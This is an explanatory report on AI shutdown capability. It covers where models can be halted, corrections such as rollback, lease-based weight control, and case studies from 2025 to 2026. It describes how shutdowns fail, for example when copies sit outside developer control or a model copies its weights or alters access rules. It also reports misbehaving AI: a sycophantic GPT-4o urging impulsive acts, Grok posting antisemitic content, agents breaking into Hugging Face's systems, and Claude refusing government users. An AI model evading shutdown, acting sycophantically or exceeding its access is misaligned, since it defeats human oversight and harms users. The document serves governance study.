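# How the way an AI model is deployed determines whether it can be stopped

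## What has to stop, and what a halt requires

An AI model's deployment architecture covers who holds the model, whose machines run it and how users reach it. It largely determines whether anybody can stop the model once it is in use. Training a model is a long computation that produces a file of learned numbers, called the weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. A halt is the end of all inference by a given model. Slowing the model, restricting it or replacing it with another version are milder measures, though people often use the same words for them.

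Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on machines run by or for the developer. Users send requests through an app, or their software sends them through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also place copies of the weights on machines controlled by a cloud partner, a business or a government (customer-held copies). Others publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. People can also make derivatives of an existing model by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, compressing it, or training a second model on its outputs (distillation).

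An agent is a model plus a program that lets it act, for example by running code or sending mail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the two because the model only produces output, while the program acts on it. When an agent sends an email, the model produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. Somebody can therefore stop the agent by revoking the program's password, closing its account or cutting its connection, even if the model keeps producing output. But this leaves the same model running for everybody else. Halting the model instead leaves the program, its passwords and its scheduled jobs in place.

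### From closed to downloadable

People can copy a model's weights, but they can also use the model without ever holding the file. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of safe deployment on this distinction. A developer who keeps the weights and only provides access can watch how people use the model, change the rules, shut out a user or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Sharing the file gives up most of this control, because nobody can take information back and the first recipients can pass it on. Withholding one piece of the release does not help much either. When Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last bit of code needed to produce text, users could find substitutes online.

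Shevlane saw a time-limited license key as a partial remedy for copies on users' own machines, since the software would stop working unless the developer renewed the key. He expected this to be less secure than keeping the model in the cloud. He also addressed the complaint that his approach gives a few companies a lot of power. He replied that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. The complaint still applies wherever no such body exists.

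A year later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels:

- fully closed, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher
- staged, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months
- hosted, such as the image generator Midjourney
- API access, such as OpenAI's GPT-3
- downloadable, such as Meta's OPT-175B
- fully open, such as GPT-J, for which the research collective EleutherAI released every component

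Each step toward openness makes outside auditing and research easier and misuse harder to control. For a halt, the step from an API to a download matters far more than the step from a hosted app to an API, which changes what users can do with the model but not who holds the weights. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back. This can also happen without the developer's consent. Stability AI at first only hosted its image model Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

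In 2023, hardware still offered some protection because ordinary computers could not run the largest models, even those anyone could download. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes this barrier weakening as compression allows consumer machines to provide abilities that once needed cloud-scale computing. The gradient also tracks only what users can access, so it does not show when a model that looks hosted from outside is stored on several companies' machines.

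### Milder measures, and shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity practice to list five types of measures a developer can take when a model already in use proves dangerous.

| Correction | Examples | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block an account; admit only an approved list | The model, for everyone still allowed in |
| Frequency limits | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users | The model, at lower volume |
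| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs; shorten the text it can process; withdraw fine-tuning | The model, with fewer functions |
| Use-case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses; cut off outside tools | The model, for permitted uses |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut power; destroy the files | Any copy outside the developer's control |

Only a shutdown can amount to a halt, but O'Brien and colleagues use the word for four different acts, not all of which do. Pulling a model from the market, as Anthropic did with two Claude models in June 2026, ends customers' access, but the developer's own staff may still be running it. Cutting power to the machines running a model ends inference on them, but a stored copy of the weights can be started on others. Decommissioning destroys the model's data and systems. A moratorium bars redeployment until an independent review approves it, so it can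 only maintain a halt that is already in place.

Rollback replaces a running version with an earlier one, which ends inference by the newer version and keeps the service going. It is often the sensible choice, but it fails if the older version has the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once.

Their whole scheme assumes that the developer still controls access. They considered these restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models. Even for hosted models, developers' written policies can be vague about which measure applies when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which lists rollback, withdrawal and, as a last resort, deletion of the model. The reviewers asked exactly what would trigger any of these measures.

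### Levels and their owners

A shutdown order is useful only if it goes to somebody who can carry it out, and that is often not the developer. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out the levels at which someone can intervene, from the chips and buildings up to the software and networks through which a model acts. Each level has one or more owners with technical control, who can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network owner can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many, and an infrastructure owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Because broader action does more collateral damage, CSET advises finding out where an incident comes from, choosing the least disruptive measure that would end it, and working out who controls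 that measure and how to reach them.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), identifies several of these owners in a six-step sequence of responses. The developer and whoever deploys the model are responsible for monitoring. The developer or a cloud provider can disconnect the system from the network or revoke its credentials, and the developer can shut down the model itself. The last three steps fall to the data center operator, the companies that carry internet traffic, and the electric utility, in that order. The later steps are less targeted but no more certain to work. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost grid power. Shutting down the model can also fail if copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control.

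Commercial products offer the same range of stops, from narrow to broad, within one customer's system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", made by Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Even the account-wide setting stops only agents, and the underlying model keeps serving other companies. Hardware controls also vary. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches for data centers alongside limits on the links between chips, which restrict a workload but may not end it.

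### Five tests of a credible halt

A named party has a halt capability if it has tested that it can bring about a halt within a known time and can confirm the result, so owning a switch is not enough. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists deployment corrections among the field's open technical problems. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI incidents, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he kept, no stop occurred. The database covers deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores as well as agents, so this is not a failure rate for model halts, but it does suggest that stopping is far from routine. Where a stop was possible and nobody made one, what was missing was usually legal authority for informational and economic harms, and technical means for physical harms and agents.

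A credible halt must reach every copy of the model, take effect quickly, cover derivatives and leftover processes, be possible to confirm, and have drawbacks small enough that someone would go through with it.

In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cutoff "technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. One reason is that inference needs far less computing power than training. As Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. The operator's cooperation matters as much as the model's location. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models at the inference stage and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable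 state running the model for itself. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place, so the chip described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would work only if it had recently received permission.

The time it takes to stop a model includes the time before anyone gives the order. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Even a developer that could shut down its servers in a minute would have acted days late. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for dangers that can be defined in advance and move too fast for humans to respond, with manual triggers for whatever the automatic ones miss. A halt takes even longer at a level whose owner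 waits for a court order.

After the original model is halted, a fine-tuned version may still be running under another company's control, and a student model trained by distillation has its own weights, so it can keep running too. Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions built into the model, though Ansari notes that controls on the surrounding platform can persist. Agents leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions they have already sent, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn. Some effects continue even after a clean stop. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from desalination plants, and halting it does not immediately restore the water because the plants need days to recover.

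Confirming that the model has stopped is the test people most easily skip. A provider may see requests to its API fall to zero while a batch job, an internal test or a partner's copy keeps running. The last question on CSET's list for anyone issuing an order is how to evaluate and verify the intervention. For a hosted model, the developer can check each machine if it has a complete list of them. For copies elsewhere, it needs evidence from whoever runs them, and for downloaded weights there is no list to check against.

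Finally, a halt requires someone willing to accept the disruption it causes. Pilots can abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, and aviation rules require them to, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3 percent of the time. Vermeer expects AI companies to behave similarly because their incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch". Past shutdowns are weak evidence to the contrary. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. They propose that developers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance, which could be an earlier model, conventional software or human staff. They also suggest that safety-critical customers could keep their access while everyone else loses it. This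 exemption makes a developer more likely to act, but it restricts the model rather than halting it, because inference continues for the exempted customers.

### A worked illustration

Suppose that using a model causes 100 units of harm a day, in proportion to how much it runs. Machines the developer controls cause 95 of those units, and copies elsewhere cause the other 5. The developer orders a halt. The machines it controls take 8 hours to stop and cause 95 × 8/24, or about 32 units, in that time. The outside copies run for 30 more days and cause 5 × 30 = 150 units.

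The outside copies account for 5 percent of use but cause about 82 percent of the harm after the order. The halt was still well worth making, since without it the 30 days would have brought 3,000 units of harm instead of about 182. Cutting the developer's response from eight hours to one would save about 28 more units, and ending the outside copies six days sooner would save 30. If the developer takes eight hours and the outside copies run for the full 30 days, the outside copies cause more than half of the remaining harm once their share of use passes about 1.1 percent.

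The weakest assumption is probably that the outside share stays at 5 units a day. Some users who lose the hosted model will look for another copy, and those with harmful aims have a strong incentive to. If a third of the displaced use moved to the outside copies, those copies would cause about 37 units a day, and their 30-day total would rise from 150 to roughly 1,100.

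## Stopping a model that its developer hosts

A hosted model is the easiest kind to stop because every request passes through machines the developer runs or rents, and the developer can interrupt the request at any of them. The choice of machine affects how much stops and what happens to work in progress.

### From the key to the chips

Each request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. People who use an app log in instead. The request first reaches a gateway, which checks the key and the account's permissions and spending limits. A router then matches the model name in the request to a group of machines running that model. On one of those machines, a program called the model server holds the weights in memory and passes the request to the chips, which compute the answer a small piece at a time. The details vary by provider, but the order is usually the same.

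| Where the provider intervenes | What stops | How to undo it | Requests in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | One customer's access | Restore the key or issue a new one | Usually finish; the next one fails |
| Gateway | All customers' requests for a named model | Change the setting back | Usually finish; the next one fails |
| Router | Traffic to that model, though another model may answer instead | Point the name back at the model | Usually finish on the original model |
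| Model server | Inference on that machine | Load the weights again | Finish if the provider waits for them; otherwise break off mid-answer |
| Chips | Everything running on them, including other models | Restore power and restart the software | Lost |

Only a stop at the model servers or the chips ends inference. A stop at the key, gateway or router blocks customers' access to a model that may still be loaded and ready, so it is quick to apply and undo. Anthropic blocked access this way by accident on July 17, 2026. *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), by the outage tracker IsDown, reports that a mistaken requirement for usage credits made the company's Fable 5 model unavailable for about 1.2 hours in the chat app, the coding tool and the API. Anthropic fixed the fault by removing the requirement, though some users had to relaunch their apps.

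A stop at the router can be much less noticeable. Anthropic screens requests to Fable with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous uses. When a classifier blocks a request, the Claude apps can run it again on one of Anthropic's Opus models in the same conversation and show the user a notice. The apps have this turned on by default, but API customers have to set it up themselves.

An agent makes many requests in one run, so blocking the key or the gateway ends the run at the next request, even if the agent is partway through a task. An agent moving a company's customer records might stop after copying only half of them. If the agent's program saved its progress, somebody can resume the run later. Switching the run to a second model avoids the interruption, but the second model then continues from the first one's plan, which is undesirable if the provider stopped the first model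 for misbehaving.

### Rollbacks and pinned versions

To halt a model, the provider only has to stop the servers. To roll it back, the provider has to load the earlier version on enough machines to carry the traffic, then move users across while watching for errors. The faulty version keeps answering some users until the move is complete.

API customers can often specify a model by an alias or by a pinned name. An alias lets the provider choose which version answers, often the latest. A pinned name always refers to the same version, and businesses use it so that an update cannot change how their product behaves. If a version is faulty, the provider can point the alias at an earlier one, but customers who pinned the faulty version will keep using it. The provider has to withdraw that version separately, and those customers' software then fails unless they have arranged a fallback. Releasing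 a newer model doesn't stop the old one either. *Claude Fable 5*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists that model as a "legacy" version still offered beside Fable 5.1 at the same price.

OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows how long the steps can take. The company began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this was clear by Sunday. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The change softened the behavior without altering the model's weights. OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service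 stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Free users got the earlier version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days, and the rollback took only one of those days. OpenAI took much of the remaining time to notice the problem. Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. Acting on the testers' doubts would have saved more time than any improvement to the rollback.

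xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong in July 2025 for a different reason, at least by the company's own account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes that account at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that affected how Grok replied to posts on the social network X. The update brought back a set of old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Grok was soon praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies. xAI noticed on the morning of July 8 and began investigating, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific, when the company disabled the bot on X. Grok thus kept posting for several hours after xAI knew something was wrong, even though pausing its replies did not require knowing the cause.

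xAI stopped only one channel. Users could still chat with Grok privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes. If the fault lay entirely in the instructions for public replies, then pausing those replies and removing the instructions was enough. But Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested a deeper problem on July 12. In a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces, he said he had spent hours trying to keep Grok from both political extremes by changing the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, part of the cause was in the weights, and those were still in use in private chats throughout the pause.

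### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organizations for defending software. That week Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

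The White House and Anthropic describe what followed differently. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House AI adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The White House called export controls a last resort after hours of persuasion, while Anthropic described a 90-minute ultimatum that came without specific information about the threat, according to Digital Today. These accounts are compatible, since officials may well have spent hours arguing about a jailbreak without handing over the evidence that worried them.

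The shutdown times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and two IsDown service notices, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

| June 12, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government tells Anthropic by phone to take both models down within 90 minutes |
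| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written export-control order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models in its chat app and API |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic therefore gave notice about three and a half hours after the order, and users had lost access by a little over four and a half hours after the order. These times are probably a poor measure of how fast the switch itself works, because Amodei and his colleagues were still talking with the administration after learning that the export rules were coming, and the company also had to decide what the order required. No published account of the evening separates the time spent on legal and managerial work from the time spent on technical work.

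The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to any destination worldwide. The requirement also covered any "'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

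#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking ability. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

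The written case for the order was thinner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries but did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. The article also questions whether the rules cover this kind of access. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reports. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said it did not need such a review.

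Anthropic complied but objected. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic thought such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

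Anthropic's later tests support its view of the specific finding. Amazon's researchers had obtained working code to exploit one vulnerability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

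These results provide less evidence about the government's broader worry that a different jailbreak might reach abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and it expects that people will eventually find jailbreaks that open up a wide range of abilities. It responds that no tester had found one for Fable 5 and that its monitoring was meant to catch them. Neither side's published evidence settles whether that justified keeping the model available, which depends on how much risk one accepts from an attack nobody has yet demonstrated.

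#### What customers lost

People using the chat app could pick another Claude model, but businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more work to do. Netlify, which hosts websites and offers its customers a gateway to AI models, reported failing requests on the morning of June 13, about seven and a half hours after Anthropic's notice. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, more than two weeks before the model returned.

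Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their systems for anything that could still call either model, including aliases, routing rules and fallbacks. The law firm was especially concerned about software that automatically adopts the newest model. Such software could have made a company dependent on Fable 5 within three days of its release without anyone there choosing it. The firm also warned that switching to another model might require a new review of customer commitments and data rules, so a regulated business could have to wait even if its systems could switch immediately.

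Stopping a model can also strain the models its customers switch to. About 73 minutes after the suspension notice, Anthropic logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8, an obvious substitute. The log, which IsDown (2026) copies, lists no cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on other days that week, so this may be a coincidence. A provider planning a halt would still want spare capacity on the model it expects customers to use next.

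On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1. Customers who reached it through other companies' clouds waited slightly longer. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the 18-day suspension was an awkward length for contracts, because it was longer than the outages that service credits usually cover but shorter than those that may let a customer terminate. The law firm also notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so.

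Anthropic restored the service with a newly trained classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Some customers did not return automatically. Cosmic, which sells content-management software, had moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 during the suspension. It told those customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that the agents would stay on that model unless somebody switched them back.

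### A willing operator and a passive model

In all three cases the company that ran the model carried out the stop. The June shutdown comes closest to a case without that cooperation. The government wanted the models down by 2:30 p.m., and Anthropic left them up until it had a legal order. Officials could not shut the models down themselves, so if Anthropic had defied the order too, they would have had to go to court or to whoever owned the machines. The events of June 12 don't indicate how long that would have taken.

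The companies' accounts don't show any of the models resisting, but the models had little opportunity to. A chatbot that only answers requests has no access to the gateway that admits those requests or to the machines that run the model, whereas an agent that maintains its developer's servers might have access to both. These cases are therefore weak evidence about stopping a model that is working against its operator, especially one that can copy its weights or change access rules.

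The June case also tested the developer's ability to stop a model but hardly tested its ability to detect a problem. Outside researchers found the jailbreak within days of the release, reported it to the developer and named the model involved. Nobody had reported any harm from it. During a real attack, the developer might first have to work out which model was responsible, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

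The shutdown was probably not a complete halt either. The order did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models, and the company spent the next two weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government, which almost certainly required running the model. The case shows that a developer can remove a model from public use within hours, but not that it can stop all inference.

### Why Anthropic switched off everyone

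The government's order was meant to keep foreigners from using two models, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Every request specifies a model, so a provider can block a model without knowing anything about the user. To block users by nationality, it would need information that requests don't contain and that most account holders have never had to supply.

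Blocking users by location would not have satisfied the order. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States and in allied countries. Under the rules, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organization not incorporated in the US, according to Harvard Law Review. A German tourist in Chicago therefore counted as foreign. Sending the model abroad needed a license even if the user was an American in Berlin, who was not a foreign person. A passport check would have wrongly excluded some lawful residents.

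Business customers made it even harder to separate foreign users from Americans. One API key can serve thousands of employees, or a product whose users deal only with the company selling it. Greenberg Traurig points out that the restriction could cover requests from internal tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins. Anthropic could have asked each customer to certify its users, but many customers would have needed time to find out who those users were. Anthropic also had an incentive to shut the model down for everyone, because blocking Americans would only hurt its business, while letting a foreign user through could be a violation. Spencer Fane notes that export-control directives carry criminal penalties.

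Filtering by what users asked for would have fit the problem better, and the government's initial demand allowed this by letting Anthropic fix the jailbreak instead. But the company had no suitable filter on June 12. The improved classifier was ready only by the end of the month, after joint work with the government and Amazon, so filtering could not meet a 90-minute deadline or an order with immediate effect.

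Selective access returned first for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic already knew. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to restore the model to a list of named organizations, over 100 of them according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, which also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic no longer had to check each employee's nationality, only whether an account belonged to a listed organization. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, so the government could now cut off one organization without affecting the rest. Fable 5 had far too many users for such a list, and it stayed unavailable to all of them until the controls ended.

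## Copies run by partners and customers, and permissions that expire

Anthropic could not complete its June shutdown alone, because some customers reached Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud and Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut them off. A developer whose model runs on someone else's machines needs the owner's help to stop it, unless the developer arranged beforehand for the copy to stop working when its permission isn't renewed.

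### Four places to run a copy

| Where the copy runs | Who holds the weights | Who can stop it | How the developer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company | The company's word, plus test requests |
| Customer's private cloud | The customer, or a contractor running the machines | Whoever runs the machines | Usage reports, if the customer allows them |
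| Isolated or classified network | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor | The customer's word |
| Phone or laptop | The device's owner | The owner, or the maker through an update | Reports from devices that connect |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, with one account per developer in each region where Bedrock is available. The developer cannot enter these accounts, read Bedrock's logs or see customers' prompts, so only AWS can halt the model there, and it must do so in every region. The developer can open an ordinary customer account and check that its requests fail, but they would also fail if AWS had only closed the gateway and left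 the model loaded behind it. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure also serve other developers' models from their own data centers, so a developer that sells one model through several clouds needs each provider to halt it.

Developers may also be losing a source of information about their models on Bedrock. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* listed a setting that let AWS share customers' requests and the model's answers with the developer, and certain models required it. A developer receiving that data might have noticed requests still arriving after a supposed halt. A later edition of *Data retention*, for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, labels the setting "legacy". Where a developer requires human review of how customers use its model, AWS now does the review there and does not pass on the content. This gives customers more privacy but makes the developer rely more on AWS.

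In a private cloud, the model runs on machines reserved for one customer, often in the customer's own building. Google Distributed Cloud, for example, can run Google's Gemini models on a customer's premises with or without a connection to Google. The customer can switch off the machines at any time. The developer may receive usage reports, but it cannot tell a customer that blocks the reports from one that has stopped using the model.

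An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so the developer cannot send a stop signal to a model running on it or receive usage reports from it. The developer has to ask the people who run the network to stop the model, and then has to take their word that they did.

Small models such as Google's Gemini Nano run directly on phones. The company that supplied the model can remove it with a software update, but only from phones that connect and install the update. Most copies might disappear within days or weeks, while a phone that stays offline could run the model indefinitely. If a phone stops reporting, the company can't tell whether it is broken, sitting in a drawer or still in use.

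### Could Anthropic switch off the military's Claude?

In 2026, the case of the isolated network came before two courts in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. US defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work, on platforms run by its partners. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department argued in part that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the military was using it.

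The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes both sides' filings. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of March 2 that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behavior during operations. In a declaration of March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during a military operation.

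Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the technology differently in his own declaration. He said Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or its main contractor, and cannot access, alter or shut down that copy after deployment. By his account, the copy does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate appeal, stated that on classified systems the company had "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence" Claude.

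The government then changed its argument. In his next declaration, on March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic might shut off access and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the threat was a "poisoned" new version. In August Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models.

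The department had the most to gain from proving that Anthropic had a remote switch, so the fact that it stopped alleging one is strong evidence that none existed. This doesn't rule out sabotage through an update, because a fault could be hidden in the new version of the model itself. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning this. The department would also have to test and install the new version first, so Anthropic could not use an update to stop a running copy unless the department cooperated.

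A month later, on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority therefore does not appear to have meant the original fear of a remote switch.

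Such a refusal can disrupt an operation, but it comes from the model's training, and nobody at Anthropic triggers it. The model also keeps running for the next request, so Anthropic could not use a refusal to halt it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

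The government itself could stop using Claude, and some agencies did so quickly. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked its employees' access as soon as the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove those products from all systems and networks. The department probably allowed this long so that offices could replace Claude, since switching off a server takes much less time.

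Anthropic limited its claim about classified systems to "existing arrangements". It could have supplied a copy that needed regular permission to run, which it could then have stopped by withholding permission. But its inability to stop the model became a central part of its legal defense, and a military customer that feared losing the model during an operation would have had good reason to refuse such a copy.

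### How a lease on a model works

A lease is permission to run a model, and it expires unless somebody renews it. The usual design combines encrypted weights, a server that holds the key, and remote attestation, which lets hardware prove what software it is running.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer only the scrambled file.
2. The customer starts the developer's approved software in a protected area of the machine, whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read.
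3. The chip computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The signed statement also includes a random number just sent by the developer's server, so the customer cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The server checks the signature, the fingerprint and the customer's permission. If all are in order, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected area can read.
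5. The software unlocks the weights and runs the model. When the lease expires, it erases the key and the unlocked weights unless the server has renewed the permission.

To halt the model, the developer stops renewing the lease. This works even if the customer is uncooperative, because the customer could block a shutdown signal but cannot issue a renewal. The developer also knows when the copy must have stopped, even if the customer reports nothing. If the developer stops renewing a 24-hour lease at noon on Monday, the copy must have stopped by noon on Tuesday.

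That conclusion depends on the hardware working as designed. A customer who can turn back the machine's clock could extend the lease, so the timer has to run inside the protected area. Someone with physical access and enough skill might extract the key or the unlocked weights and then run the model without a lease, as anyone can with public weights.

Leases also work less well on isolated networks and phones. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry each renewal in by hand. The customer could run a key server inside the network instead, but then its own staff would control the renewals, and the developer would again have to trust them. On a phone, a short lease would remove one of the main attractions of a local model, its ability to work without a connection.

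### How long a lease should last

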